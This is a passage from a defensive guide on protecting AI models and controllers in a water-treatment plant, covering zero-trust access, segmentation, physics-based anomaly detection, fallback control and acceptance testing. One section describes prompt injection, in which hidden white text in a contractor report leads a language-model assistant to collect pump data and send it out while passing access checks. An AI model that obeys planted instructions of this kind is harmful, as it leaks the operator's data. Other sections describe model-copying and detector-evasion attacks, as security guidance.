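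Remote access is a weak point even when it goes through a dedicated gateway or jump host. Dragos says in *Launched*, the announcement of its annual review, that 73% of all the incidents it has ever handled involved stolen or misused credentials for one of these systems. A single entry point is easier to monitor than ten, but everyone's access then depends on how well the owner protects that point.

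Many owners don't know how many remote access points they have. In a 2025 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, 31% of respondents had no central inventory of them, according to Dragos (2025). Only 10% reported full visibility at Level 2, where the example plant's pump controller runs.

### Virtual networks, air gaps and memory sticks

A virtual local area network (VLAN) lets one physical switch carry several networks, separated only by the switch's settings. This is cheap and flexible, but a technician who assigns one socket to the wrong VLAN can put an office printer on the control network. The printer will work normally, so nobody has a reason to look for the mistake. CISA therefore recommends checking segmentation continuously.

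The table of permitted flows makes that check fairly simple. A passive monitor records which devices actually communicate, and a program lists every pair missing from the table. In the example plant, any traffic between the office network and the pump controller would appear on that list.

An air-gapped network has no connection to any other network. A contractor's laptop or an undocumented modem can create a connection without anybody updating the network diagram. CISA advises against buying equipment whose security depends on an air gap, because the owner may not find out that the network is no longer isolated.

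Staff can carry memory sticks past air gaps and diodes in both directions. AI gives them new reasons to do so, since training data has to leave the plant and new models have to come in. A month of data from all 51 signals takes up about half a gigabyte, which fits on almost any stick. Retraining the model inside the monitoring zone removes the need for most of these transfers.

Some files must still come in, such as an update from the pump controller's installer. CISA recommends encrypting the data on removable media, verifying digital signatures, restricting who may use the devices and auditing their use. It also suggests opening files in an isolated test environment first, where feasible. For the example plant, one computer at the OT boundary could do all of this, and staff could block the USB ports on the other machines. Someone must be able to unblock a port in an emergency, because a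 backup on a memory stick may be the quickest way to restore a failed PLC.

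## Check every request to the model and from it

A firewall rule that lets the installer reach the pump controller's server also lets in anyone who has stolen the installer's password. Segmentation limits which machines can connect, and zero trust adds checks on who may use a permitted connection, from which device and for what purpose. These checks stop most requests from people and programs with no legitimate reason to use the model, but they do much less against someone who has one.

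### How a zero-trust system reaches a decision

NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, the standard US description of the approach, divides the work among three components:

- The policy engine decides whether to allow a request, and records the decision.
- The policy administrator carries out the decision by opening or closing the connection. It also issues any temporary credential, such as a session key.
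- The policy enforcement point sits between the requester and the resource, and passes or blocks the traffic.

One product may do more than one of these jobs. The enforcement point is often a gateway in front of a server, sometimes paired with a program on the user's laptop. The three components communicate over a network that ordinary users can't reach, so someone who can query a model shouldn't be able to reach the system that sets the rules.

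The policy engine checks who or what is making the request, whether their device has the latest security updates, and what the resource requires. It can also use the time, the location, recent reports of attacks and the requester's past behaviour.

There are two main ways to combine this information. With fixed criteria, a request must meet every condition. With a score, each signal has a weight, and the total must exceed a threshold. For example, if each signal is between 0 and 1:

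score = 0.5 × identity + 0.3 × device + 0.2 × behaviour

Suppose the threshold is 0.75. Someone with the right login and an approved laptop who suddenly downloads a year of data at 3 a.m. scores 0.5 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.8, so the download goes ahead. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would block it, but would also block an engineer who is behaving normally on a laptop that has missed a few updates, because the laptop's device value of 0.4 brings the engineer's total down to 0.82.

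NIST favours scoring each request partly on past behaviour, because scores adapt faster than rules that people have to edit. That makes sense for an office, but fixed criteria are probably better for commands to a pump, since operators can predict the result and engineers can test every case.

An enforcement point cannot control what happens behind it. NIST compares this to an airport, where everyone who has passed the security check can walk around the boarding area. If one gateway guards the whole control network, an intruder who gets past it can reach every PLC. Gateways should therefore be as close as possible to the devices and models they protect.

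### Three requests in the example plant

The rules for three typical requests might look like this:

| | Vendor engineer tests the maintenance model | Pump controller sends a pump setting | Language-model assistant reads the historian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Named account, second login factor and company laptop | Certificate on the controller's server | The assistant's own account, plus the planner who asked |
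| Rule | Up to 40 test rows for an open support case, within two hours | Write the speed settings of named pumps and nothing else | Read daily pump summaries from the past 90 days, if the planner may see them too |
| Log | Engineer, case number, inputs, outputs and times | Setting, time, certificate and model version | Planner, question, data requested and answer |
| On refusal | The connection closes, and a supervisor can approve more rows | Conventional control takes over, and operators get an alarm | The planner sees the reason, and repeated refusals alert the security staff |

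In the first case, a planner at the waterworks thinks the maintenance model has missed a failing pump, and a vendor engineer wants to run some test rows through the model. The engineer's laptop sends the request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. If the policy engine approves the request, the administrator sends connection details and a session key to the laptop and to the gateway in front of the model. The gateway counts the rows and closes the connection when the engineer reaches the row limit or the two hours are up.

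All of this happens on the vendor's computers, so the waterworks can't enforce the rule directly, but it can put the rule in the contract and ask for the log entries that involve its own data.

The pump controller sends a setting every second, or 86,400 a day, and the policy engine doesn't have to approve each one. In NIST's model, the engine grants access for a session, and the identity check may come some time before a particular transaction. The engine could approve the controller for 24 hours at a time. The gateway in front of the PLC would then check only that each message has a valid signature and is for a permitted pump.

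The certificate identifies the server, so anyone who replaces the model on that server gets the controller's rights. To prevent this, the server could report the hash of its loaded model, and the policy engine could compare that hash with the list of approved versions. This helps only if the attacker does not control the program that reports the hash.

In the third case, planners in the office use an assistant based on a large language model to ask about pump repairs. It reads the copy of the historian in the DMZ and has no route into the plant. In the AI guide, CISA and its partners advise owners to log AI systems under separate identities from ordinary users and machines. If the assistant used the planner's account, an investigator couldn't tell which of them had downloaded the data. The rule also has to account for the planner's rights, or planners could use the assistant to get data they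 aren't allowed to see.

### Accounts and logins in a plant

In the April 2026 zero-trust guide, CISA advises against directly connecting IT and OT identity systems. Many companies manage accounts with Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of users and computers. Intruders such as Volt Typhoon, a group that US agencies link to the Chinese state, have stolen Active Directory credentials from office networks. If the plant uses the same accounts, those credentials may work there too.

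The example plant's data engineer would therefore have separate office and plant accounts, with different passwords. The main drawback is that somebody has to close both when the engineer leaves. A small waterworks could easily forget the second one, so its leaving checklist should include both accounts.

Many controllers don't support a second login factor, such as a code from a phone. CISA recommends requiring one where feasible, even if only at the jump host, and for changes to the firmware or logic of critical systems. Physical presence can also serve as a second factor. For instance, the plant could allow changes to the pump controller's program only from a workstation in a locked control room.

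CISA also advises treating any account as privileged, whatever its title, if it could compromise the plant's safety or integrity. With AI systems, that includes accounts that can raise the detector's alarm threshold or choose its retraining data, because someone using them could hide an attack without touching a PLC.

Time limits work well for vendor accounts. If the installer's account is active only during two four-hour visits a year, a stolen password is useless more than 99.9% of the time. However, an attacker who already controls the installer's laptop can wait for the next visit. Approval also has to be quick, because staff who wait an hour for access to a failing pump may set up an unapproved connection.

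A credential vault stores passwords centrally and changes them regularly. It would have helped at the larger Polish heat and power plant, where saved shortcuts contained the jump hosts' passwords. CISA also recommends recording privileged sessions and sending the recordings out of the OT network over a link that can't be used to control that network.

Operators often share an account so that nobody has to log out and back in during a shift change. CISA accepts this for some plants. With a shared account, the log records which workstation a change came from but not who made it, so the owner needs shift rosters or door records to identify the person.

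Emergency (break-glass) accounts let operators act when the normal checks fail. CISA suggests giving these accounts a limited lifespan, auditing them strictly and writing the procedure down in advance. In the example plant, the password could be in a sealed envelope in the control room. The account would let an operator stop the learned controller and run the pumps by hand even if the policy engine was down, and its use would alert the plant manager. The account doesn't need access to the model files or years of historian data, and withholding that access would prevent a thief who found the envelope from using the account to download them.

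### Rights for each data point

Microsegmentation divides a network finely enough that rules apply to single devices, users or data points. CISA gives the example of setting separate read and write permissions for individual values in a PLC. The pump controller needs only a few of these:

| Data point | Pump controller | Operators | Plant engineer | Installer, during a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
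| Tank level | Read | Read | Read | Read |
| Pump speed setting | Read and write | Read and write | Read and write | Read |
| Permitted speed range | Read | Read | Read and write | Read |
| Low-level cut-off | None | Read | Read and write, on site only | None |

The third row matters most for a learned controller. If the controller could change its own permitted range, an intruder who took it over could widen the range and then send a dangerous setting.

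Rules on which devices can contact each other also limit how far an intruder can spread. Suppose the control network has 20 devices. If each can contact all the others, there are 20 × 19 = 380 one-way routes. If the plant needs only 30 of them and blocks the rest, an intruder on an average device can directly reach one or two others instead of 19. The intruder will still look for a device with more routes, such as an engineer's workstation, so those devices need the strictest checks.

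Changing microsegmentation rules automatically is riskier in a plant than in an office. A security program that isolates a suspicious device could cut a PLC off from its level sensor. The US Department of War's *Zero Trust for Operational Technology* therefore lets IT systems change the rules automatically but requires OT systems to queue each proposed change for human approval.

### Gateways for devices that can't check requests

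An old PLC may obey any correctly formatted command, whoever sent it. CISA suggests putting a gateway in front of such a device and sending the old protocol through a TLS tunnel. The gateway checks the sender's certificate, unwraps the command and passes it to the PLC. A gateway that understands the protocol can also enforce the permissions for each data point.

Before buying gateways, the owner should check whether the equipment already supports a secure version of its protocol. According to CISA, some modern protocols include security features, but these are often turned off to make devices easier to connect.

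The cable between the gateway and the PLC remains unprotected. Someone who opens the cabinet can connect a laptop to that cable and bypass the gateway, so the gateway should be in the same locked cabinet as the PLC. One gateway for several PLCs is cheaper, but it can't stop a compromised PLC from sending commands to its neighbours.

### How a valid user can still copy a model

NIST acknowledges that an attacker with valid credentials may still reach anything the account is allowed to access. If the policy engine evaluates each request separately, it can miss an attack made up entirely of permitted requests. An engine that also uses the history of past requests is more likely to detect the attack. In one of NIST's examples, an employee normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day, and the system raises an alert when the number passes 100.

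Someone copying a model can stay below such a limit. Suppose the vendor's engineer handles one support case each working day and sends the permitted 40 rows. If copying the maintenance model takes 5,305 queries, as in the earlier estimate for a small network, the engineer will have enough after 133 working days, or about six months. All of these queries fit within the normal workload, so the policy engine would find nothing unusual. If the engineer opened extra cases and sent 100 rows a day, copying would take 54 working days and still not trigger an alert set at three times normal use.

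Network monitoring may not help either, because an attacker can copy a model without sending malicious commands. CISA warns that monitors inside the network usually don't detect the misuse of remote access until the attacker sends such commands.

Limiting what permitted users can submit and see is more useful. The vendor could have engineers choose test rows from a fixed library instead of typing in their own. At the plant, the policy engine could withhold exact detector scores from any account that has recently downloaded the matching sensor readings. Two people working together could get around that rule, and a few engineers will need an exception to investigate alarms.

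If the vendor discovers after the copying is over that an engineer has been selling data, it can use the log to see which inputs and answers the engineer had. The vendor can then estimate how good a copy could be and decide whether to retrain the model. The log needs strict protection, and so does the tool for managing access rules. NIST warns that attackers can use that tool to learn which accounts are worth stealing.

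### Why a misled assistant passes the checks

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model will read.

Suppose a contractor's inspection report contains a line in tiny white type telling the assistant to collect pump data and send it to an outside address. When a planner asks for a summary of the report, the assistant follows the hidden instruction and requests the data from the historian. The request comes from the right account, during office hours, while the assistant is working on a task the planner gave it. The policy engine allows the request because it checks who is making it and has no way to detect that the hidden line prompted it.

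NIST describes a more general version of this problem, in which an attacker tricks a software agent into using rights that the attacker lacks. It also warns that agents may go through weaker login checks than people do, for instance by presenting only an API key, which is a password for programs. Someone who steals the key can pose as the agent without having to trick it.

The most reliable protection is to give the assistant very few rights. Under the rule in the table, it can read ten numbers a day for each of 12 pumps, going back 90 days. An attacker could get at most 10,800 values, which would not help them copy the anomaly detector. If the assistant could read all 51 signals at full detail, the same attack could expose about 397 million values.

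The owner should also limit what the assistant can do with the data. An assistant that reads documents from outside the company shouldn't be able to send email or open web links without approval. If there are too many approval requests, planners will probably start approving them without reading them, so it may be simpler to remove the sending function.

CISA and its partners recommend inspecting prompts and outputs with data loss prevention tools, which look for sensitive information leaving the company. They also advise regular attack exercises against AI systems. Both are worth doing, but a filter that looks for tables of numbers might miss the same numbers written out as words.

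The risks grow if the company connects the assistant to other systems. A misled assistant could cancel the inspection of a failing pump if it can edit work orders, or give an attacker an account if it can change access rules. In a waterworks, the convenience of either permission does not justify the risk.

### What the checks do against each attack

| Attack | What the checks prevent | What they slow | What they only record |
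|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a model by querying it | Queries from anyone without permission | Queries from a permitted user, through limits | Slow copying within normal use |
| Copying the controller by recording its traffic | Access from devices outside its segment | The search for a place to listen | Often nothing, because listening requires no request |
| Stealing the model file | Downloads by most accounts | Theft with a password that works only at certain times | Downloads by the data engineer |
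| Sending false readings | Readings from unknown devices or altered after signing | The spread from one PLC to others | False readings from a genuine sensor or a compromised PLC |
| Poisoning the training data | Direct changes to the historian by most accounts | Changes that need a second person's approval | False data that arrives through normal channels |
| Misleading the pump controller | Commands to other equipment | | Harmful settings for the pumps it may control |
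| Misleading the assistant | Anything beyond its own rights | Sending data out, if a person must approve it | Reading data it is allowed to read |

Zero trust is strongest against intruders who need to move from one system to another, as most do, and weakest when the attacker's data or commands come from a genuine device. For example, a policy engine can confirm that a tank level reading came from the right PLC, but not that the reading is accurate.

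### The defence department's list and ISA's mapping

The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, published guidance in November 2025 that lists 105 zero-trust activities for its control systems. MeriTalk's *DOD Issues Zero Trust OT Guidance* counts 84 in the minimum "target" level and 21 in the advanced level. A July 2025 directive requires every part of the department to reach at least the target level, including for its control systems.

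A waterworks could use the list to check its own plans, especially since the guidance uses a drinking-water system as its example. The target level includes an inventory of all accounts and devices, a system for managing privileged access, and blocking unknown devices by default. Confidence scores for access decisions appear only at the advanced level. The assessor can remove an activity that doesn't suit a system but has to document why.

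The guidance differs somewhat from CISA's on identity. Department of War officials want OT to have its own identity provider, separate from the one for office IT, but they also want department-approved services that work across the organisation to replace local login systems. CISA warns against direct trust between IT and OT identity systems. A large military organisation may have the staff to manage these connections safely, but a small waterworks probably doesn't, so it should follow CISA and keep its IT and OT identity systems separate.

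The department's list mainly covers controls against remote attackers. The department warns that these may not be enough against someone with physical access, and it leaves fences, locks and cameras to other specialists. Physical access is a large part of the problem for a waterworks with unstaffed pumping stations.

ISAGCA's *Zero Trust Outcomes Using ISA/IEC 62443 Standards* (2024) takes a different approach. ISAGCA is a cybersecurity alliance set up by the International Society of Automation (ISA), and its white paper matches zero-trust ideas to requirements that many plants already use:

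| Zero trust | ISA/IEC 62443 |
|---|---|
| The resource to protect | Zone |
| Permitted network traffic | Conduit |
| Strong identity | Requirements on authentication and use |
| Secure communication | Requirements on integrity and confidentiality |
| Least privilege | Requirements on authorisation |
| Continuous monitoring | Requirements on use and on response to events |

This is useful for an owner whose equipment is built to the standard, because the equipment may already have some of the necessary functions, which only need turning on. The mapping doesn't mention AI models, so an owner would have to treat the detector and its logs as resources to protect, just like a PLC.

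ISAGCA considers some zero-trust principles unsuitable for field devices at Level 0, but notes that many systems at Level 3 and above can enforce access rules themselves. The example plant's detector is at Level 3, so it is a good place to start. The pump controller at Level 2 will probably depend more on gateways.

ISAGCA argues that zero trust doesn't work if an owner deploys it only partially, because attackers will quickly find the gaps, but NIST expects most organisations to run a mixture of old and new methods while they introduce it step by step. Both can be right if the owner fully protects one resource at a time. A gateway in front of the pump's PLC is worth having before the rest of the plant is ready, but only if nobody can bypass it through an old modem.

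### The objection that checks threaten availability

Many plant engineers worry, with good reason, that access checks will stop the plant more often than attackers do. NIST warns that an entire organisation could stop working if an attack or an operator's mistake makes the policy engine or policy administrator unreachable. It also expects badly set rules to block legitimate requests at first. Either failure could do more harm in a waterworks than in an office, because it could prevent someone from closing a valve.

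A policy engine that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If the pump controller needed fresh approval for every setting, it would lose about 31,500 settings in that time.

The answer is to design the system so that the process can continue without the policy engine. ISA/IEC 62443 already requires this in general terms: security measures must not harm essential functions, such as safety systems, control and the operator's ability to see and run the equipment, unless a risk assessment supports it. For the example plant, that leads to different behaviour for different requests when the policy engine is down:

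- Queries to the maintenance model, downloads from the historian and remote logins stop. People can wait for these.
- The pump controller continues under its existing 24-hour approval. If it renews the approval every 12 hours, an outage of up to 12 hours makes no difference. After that, conventional control takes over.
- Operators' stop buttons and the low-level cut-off never depend on the policy engine.

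Longer approvals reduce security. The policy administrator can normally make the gateway end a session immediately, but it can't do so while it is down. An intruder who takes over the controller's server during such an outage could keep sending permitted settings for up to 24 hours. The owner needs a local way to disconnect the controller, such as a switch in the control room.

Attackers can also target the fallback. The Department of War requires a way for controllers to return to older, insecure protocols when a critical mission depends on it, but it requires safeguards against misuse. Without those safeguards, an attacker could crash the policy engine to make the plant turn off its protection. At the waterworks, returning to an insecure protocol should require a deliberate action by a person on site and set off an alarm.

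NIST suggests hosting the policy engine in a secure cloud or in several locations to keep it available. A cloud service is reasonable for the office, but the plant needs a local copy to run without outside networks.

New rules should start in a mode that records refusals without enforcing them. This trial should last more than a week, since the rules have to cover a storm, a pump replacement and a power cut as well as normal days. Operators should review the recorded refusals before anyone turns enforcement on. CISA recommends putting changes to zero-trust rules through the plant's ordinary change process, with engineering and safety reviews.

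These measures address most of the objection, but each gateway is still one more device that can break, and someone has to renew its certificates. An owner who can't maintain ten gateways would be better off with two in the most important places.

### What the evidence shows

The official guides mainly give recommendations based on expert judgement. NIST lists how attackers respond to zero trust, and how well zero trust withstands network disruption, among the subjects that need more research. ISAGCA writes in a white paper that the benefits "more than justify the cost" but gives no figures. Three of the paper's four authors worked for Nozomi Networks, Schneider Electric and Rockwell Automation, which sell industrial security or control products, so this claim needs some caution.

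Real incidents indirectly support these checks. CISA reports that attackers have gained network access through insecure remote connections for vendors and operators, which second login factors and time limits are meant to make harder. But the devices that enforce the checks can also be compromised. In Poland, an attacker took over the device that served as both firewall and remote-access gateway for a wind farm. CISA therefore advises owners to patch such devices more often than other OT equipment.

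Official timetables suggest that full adoption is still years away. The Department of War's *Zero Trust Sprint Update* (2025) sets fiscal 2027 as the date for office systems to reach the target level. For OT, the provisional date is fiscal 2030, with the advanced level following in 2033. When CISA (2026) announced the joint guide, the department's chief information officer described the work on OT as "accelerated". These dates are plans and don't show how many plants have working controls today.

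An owner can measure the delay a gateway adds before installing it in the plant. The supplier can set one up on a test bench with the same model of PLC and time several hundred thousand messages with and without it. The slowest messages matter more than the average because, at one message a second, a delay that affects one in 10,000 will occur about nine times a day.

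## Add independent checks, limit what the AI can do and test the result

Access checks can't confirm that a tank-level reading is true, because a PLC signs readings from a stuck or sabotaged sensor just as it signs correct ones. The example plant therefore needs a way to detect false readings from any source, and limits on what the pump controller can do when one goes undetected.

### Checking readings against each other

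Water doesn't appear or vanish, so a tank's level has to match its flows:

change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time / surface area of the tank

Suppose 50 cubic metres of water an hour flow into a tank with a surface of 100 square metres, and 40 flow out. The tank gains 10 cubic metres an hour, so its level must rise by 10 centimetres in that time. If the level sensor reports a fall, at least one of the three readings is false, or water is escaping through a leak or an unmetered pipe. This check doesn't show which, so somebody has to investigate. But it needs no training data, and an attacker gains little by copying it because the formula is well known.

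CISA calls this approach specification-based detection. Engineers write down which behaviour is valid, much as they do for a simple safety system. The plant's anomaly detector uses the alternative, baseline-based detection, which needs a training period that covers every mode of operation. Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026), in *Detect First, Explain Later*, use four kinds of rule, which would look like this in the example plant:

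| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Flow and level | The level changes by the amount the flows predict |
| Equipment and sensor | Opening a valve increases the flow behind it |
| Range | The level in a 4-metre tank is between 0 and 4 metres |
| Rate of change | The level moves by no more than 5 centimetres a minute |

Engineers can take many of these rules from piping diagrams, PLC programs and alarm settings. The work grows mainly with the number of equipment types, since one tank rule applies to every tank.

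Physical rules cover only what the plant measures. Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, derived rules automatically from normal operation at SWaT. Five rules detected 12 of 35 attacks, and nine rules detected 20. They cite an audit in which similar rules flagged only 13 to 16 of 36 attacks. Such rules miss attacks on unmetered stages and changes small enough to pass as noise. Adding a flow meter may therefore help more than adding a second detector.

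The same rules can screen training data. Nijsse and colleagues simulated plants that train a shared detector together, with an attacker controlling some of them and passing off attack data as normal. Each plant had to show that its data obeyed the rules before its contribution counted. Even when the attacker adjusted the data to fit the rules, the check prevented about 78% of the loss in recall on the targeted attacks, though the 95% confidence interval is wide (57% to 97%). It rejected none of 25 honest datasets. The example plant's data engineer could run the tank formula over each month's readings before retraining with almost no effort.

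### When the false readings agree

Suppose the tank is losing water, with 40 cubic metres an hour flowing in and 50 flowing out. An attacker who controls all three readings reports 50 in, 40 out and a level rising by 10 centimetres an hour. These numbers satisfy the formula, so the check finds nothing, even though the reported level is 40 centimetres above the real one after two hours.

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues acknowledge in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* that this limit applies to physical checks in general. An attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can send the detector readings that match its predictions while manipulating the process at will.

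The defence is a measurement the attacker can't reach. For the tank, this could come from a float switch with its own wiring, a flow meter on another PLC, or an operator's manual gauge reading. For chemical dosing, it could come from a laboratory test of a water sample. Another level sensor on the same PLC protects against a broken sensor but not against someone who has taken over the PLC. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against alternative sensors, including their own senses.

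An attacker can also falsify commands and readings together. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (Mattos, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) simulates this for fluoride dosing, using a mathematical model of a real plant in Malaysia. The attacker changes the dose, predicts the effect with a model of the process, and subtracts the predicted effect from the sensor reading. If the attacker's model is off by 5%, 5% of the effect stays visible. Raising the fluoride concentration by 20% would then leave an error of only 1% of the normal value, which sensor noise could easily hide.

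### Adding up small errors

A stateless check judges each reading separately and raises an alarm only if the error is large. A stateful check also remembers earlier errors. In a common version, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, the detector updates a running total with every reading:

new total = old total + size of the error − allowance, or zero if the result is negative

The detector raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Engineers set the allowance slightly above the usual error, so the total stays near zero in normal operation.

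This helps against the slow attack described earlier, in which the reported level drifts from the real one by 1 millimetre a minute. A stateless check that tolerates 5 millimetres a minute would never detect it. With an allowance of 0.6 millimetres a minute and a threshold of 40 millimetres, the total grows by 0.4 millimetres a minute and the alarm comes after 100 minutes, when the tank is 10 centimetres low. But that allowance corresponds to a flow of 3.6 cubic metres an hour, or 1.8% of the 200 cubic metres an hour passing through the tank. If the flow meters are less accurate than that, the owner has to raise the allowance.

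Urbina and colleagues compared stateless and stateful checks on a real tank in a water treatment testbed. The PLC closed the inlet at a reported level of 0.8 metres, and the tank overflowed at 1.1 metres. The attacker knew exactly how the detector worked and made the reported level rise more slowly than the real one. With the stateless check, the attacker could spill a large amount of water unless the engineers accepted very frequent false alarms. The stateful check prevented a spill when its threshold allowed one false alarm every 170 minutes on average, which is still eight or nine a day from one tank.

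A detection rate is of little use for judging a detector against an attacker who adapts to stay below every threshold, because by definition the detector never catches them. Urbina and colleagues measure how far such an attacker can push the process in a given time, and compare that with the time between false alarms. An owner could ask suppliers for both numbers.

Kampourakis and colleagues also found memory essential. On HAI, a test dataset that covers power generation and water treatment, their rules caught no attacks without memory. With memory, they caught an average of 57% of the attacks per file across five data files. Two learned detectors caught nearly all the attacks but gave 328 and 723 false alarms, compared with 20 for the rules across the five files. The paper lists 4 for the rules, but that is the average per file, while the learned detectors' figures appear to be totals.

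The rules were slower, taking 77 time steps on average to raise an alarm. They also transferred poorly, so they need to be adapted to each plant. On BATADAL, the unchanged rules caught 60% of attacks with 21 false alarms, while an autoencoder caught the same share with two.

An attacker can get past a CUSUM check by keeping every error below the allowance. With an error of 0.5 millimetres a minute, the running total in the example stays at zero while the real level falls from 3 metres to 1 in about 67 hours. Ghaeini, Tippenhauer and Zhou (2019), in *Zero Residual Attacks on Industrial Control Systems and Stateful Countermeasures*, carried out an attack of this kind at SWaT, aiming to overflow a tank. The attacker doesn't need to know the alarm threshold but has to run two models at once, one of the real process and one of the detector's estimate of it.

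Ghaeini and colleagues then trained a classifier on the commands, readings, predictions and errors from the previous two minutes. Their best version had precision and sensitivity above 99% and wrongly flagged about 0.03% of normal readings, or 26 a day at one reading a second. These results are probably optimistic, because the classifier had learned from labelled examples of the same attack. *Zero Residual Attacks* does not test the classifier on kinds of attack it had never seen.

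Simple routines can catch slow attacks too. An operator who reads the tank's gauge once a day would find the level 72 centimetres lower than the screen shows.

### Limits on the pump controller

The PLC should check every setting from the learned controller against fixed bounds. This stops absurd commands, like the 999% setting that, according to Mattos and colleagues, intruders tried to enter at a Norwegian dam in 2025. The PLC should also limit how quickly settings can change, since a sudden jump in pump speed can send a pressure surge through the pipes.

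A series of permitted settings can still empty a tank, but the bounds determine how long that takes. If the pump at its highest permitted speed removes 100 cubic metres an hour more than flows in, the level falls by 1 metre an hour and takes two hours to drop from 3 metres to 1. If the bounds allowed a difference of 300 cubic metres an hour, the same drop would take 40 minutes. An owner can therefore set the bounds by working backwards from the time operators need to respond. The bounds may be too tight during a large fire or after a burst main, so operators need a way to widen them for a few hours.

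A separate safety system has to work even when the model, the PLC and the network have all failed or been compromised. In the example plant, a float switch wired into the pump's motor circuit stops the pump when the level reaches 1 metre. The switch shares no sensor or software with the controller, and nobody can change it remotely. CISA warns that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure, so the owner shouldn't count the anomaly detector as a safety device, however well it performs.

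CISA advises against letting language models make safety decisions because they can invent plausible but false information. Kampourakis and colleagues use a language model for a more suitable task: it receives a list of broken rules and writes an explanation for the operator, but it can't raise or cancel an alarm. Adding the model left detection practically unchanged. Its explanation can still be wrong, so the operator should see the broken rules beside it.

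### Returning to conventional control

CISA advises owners to define thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation and to add AI failures to their safety and emergency procedures. For the pump controller, the triggers could be ten seconds without a new setting, an alarm from the tank formula, or five minutes at the edge of the permitted range.

Conventional control reads the same sensors, though, so if the level reading is false, switching off the AI leaves the plant relying on that reading. When the owner suspects a sensor, the fallback has to run without it. Urbina and colleagues describe earlier work in which a controller stopped using suspect sensors and estimated the state of the process from its own commands. The researchers made sure that switching over because of a false alarm could never make the system unsafe. In the example plant, the pump could run at a fixed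 speed close to normal demand, with float switches protecting against high and low tank levels, while an operator goes to read the gauge.

The type of conventional controller also matters. In a simulated power grid, Urbina and colleagues tampered with equipment that adjusts the grid's frequency. A controller that responded to the accumulated error brought the frequency back to normal, while one that responded only to the current error left it off target. Neither controller corrected the lasting effect of false sensor readings.

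Mattos and colleagues reviewed 30 publicly known attacks on water and wastewater facilities over 11 years and found none that had contaminated the water supply. They attribute this largely to operators switching to manual control, as staff did at Arkansas City, Kansas, in 2024. Another possible reason is that few of the attackers were trying to contaminate the water. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may lose their manual skills, so operators should regularly run the pumps by hand.

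### Human approval and false alarms

Nobody can approve 86,400 pump settings a day. CISA suggests involving a person when, for example, a value crosses a safety threshold, another sensor gives a conflicting reading, or the equipment changes state. In the example plant, the controller could need approval to start a second pump or to let the tank fall below 1.5 metres. Approval should be needed no more than a few times per shift.

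Approval also fails when the operator sees the same false reading that the controller uses. The approval screen should therefore show an independent measurement, such as the state of the float switch or the level at the last manual check.

Alarms also take up operators' attention. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector raises 86 false alarms a day, or about one every 17 minutes. Checking them for five minutes each would take more than seven hours a day. If the plant suffers one real attack a year, operators will see about 31,500 false alarms for each genuine one. Urbina and colleagues therefore prefer to state the average time between false alarms, which is much more informative for operators than a percentage.

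In *Challenges in Machine Learning based approaches for Real-Time Anomaly Detection*, Ahmed, Raman and Mathur propose a far stricter standard based on their experience at SWaT. They think a detector for a city-scale plant should catch at least 99% of anomalies and raise less than one false alarm in six months. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the example plant would have nearly 16,000 in that time. The field has no accepted standard, so they present these figures as their own view.

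Waiting for a second abnormal reading removes many false alarms. If errors were independent, requiring two in a row would reduce false alarms from 86 a day to about one every 12 days. In practice a dirty sensor or a sticking valve can disturb many readings in a row, so the improvement would be smaller. The owner could also interrupt operators only when the detector and the tank formula both flag a problem. But an attacker would then have to fool only one of them to prevent an alert, so somebody should still do a daily review of the problems that only one of them flagged.

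### The acceptance test

The owner should test the model and its safeguards together before relying on them. CISA recommends starting with rough simulations, moving on to realistic equipment, and continuing in the live plant only after enough testing elsewhere. For the example plant, the stages could be:

1. Simulation. Testers try to copy the models and mislead them with false readings. They record the lowest real tank level that each attack causes.
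2. Hardware. A real PLC, gateway and float switch control a simulated tank. Testers send settings outside the bounds, unplug the learned controller and shut down the policy engine.
3. Live plant. The controller first only recommends settings, as at Yokkaichi. It then runs the pumps for a few hours at a time, with an operator ready to take over. Simulated attacks go only to a second copy of the detector.

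Urbina and colleagues consider simulation best for measuring the damage an attack can do, because testers can try anything without breaking equipment. Live data is best for measuring false alarms, and a physical testbed falls between the two on both measures.

The owner then needs five results. The pass marks here are examples for the fictional plant:

| Measure | How to test it | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
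| Fidelity of the best copy within the allowed queries | Testers use an ordinary account, then a week of recorded traffic | False readings prepared on the copy cause no damage |
| Detection under constrained false data | Testers control the sensors of one PLC, then of several | The real level stays at or above 1 metre every time |
| Number of paths from IT to the model | Compare the rules with actual traffic, and try to connect from an office computer | None to the detector; only the installer's jump host to the pump controller |
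| Time to isolate the model | A drill on the night shift, timed from the decision to the last closed connection | 15 minutes |
| Safe running without the model | A week on conventional control and several hours by hand | Levels and supply stay within their normal limits |

The first pass mark isn't a percentage because the owner can't always keep fidelity low. A few minutes of normal traffic might be enough to copy a simple detector. If the testers' copy is good, the owner should assume that an attacker can make one too, and check that the other safeguards still work. The maintenance model is different because the vendor can limit access to it. At 20 queries a day, testers get about 600 in a month. If that is enough for a good copy, the vendor should return less detail.

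The isolation drill depends on decisions made beforehand. CISA advises owners to decide when and where to disconnect systems and who has the authority to do it. It recommends reviewing these plans at least every quarter and testing them at least once a year. Operators should also agree which functions can continue without the connections, and for how long.

Ahmed and colleagues propose a standard of less than one false alarm in six months, which no acceptance test of reasonable length can prove. To show with 95% confidence that a detector meets it, the plant would have to run the detector for about 18 months without a false alarm. Showing less than one a week at the same confidence takes about three weeks without a false alarm. The owner could accept the detector on the weekly figure and keep counting false alarms afterwards.

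Three quiet weeks may not be typical, however. Ahmed and colleagues' model predicted a pH sensor's readings accurately during training, but its errors looked completely different in the live plant because the incoming water had changed. On another occasion, a busy server changed how often the detector received readings. A public SWaT dataset also doesn't cover the operation of several backup devices, so a detector trained on it might raise an alarm the first time one starts. The live trial should therefore include running a backup pump and cleaning a filter, and ideally a period of heavy rain.

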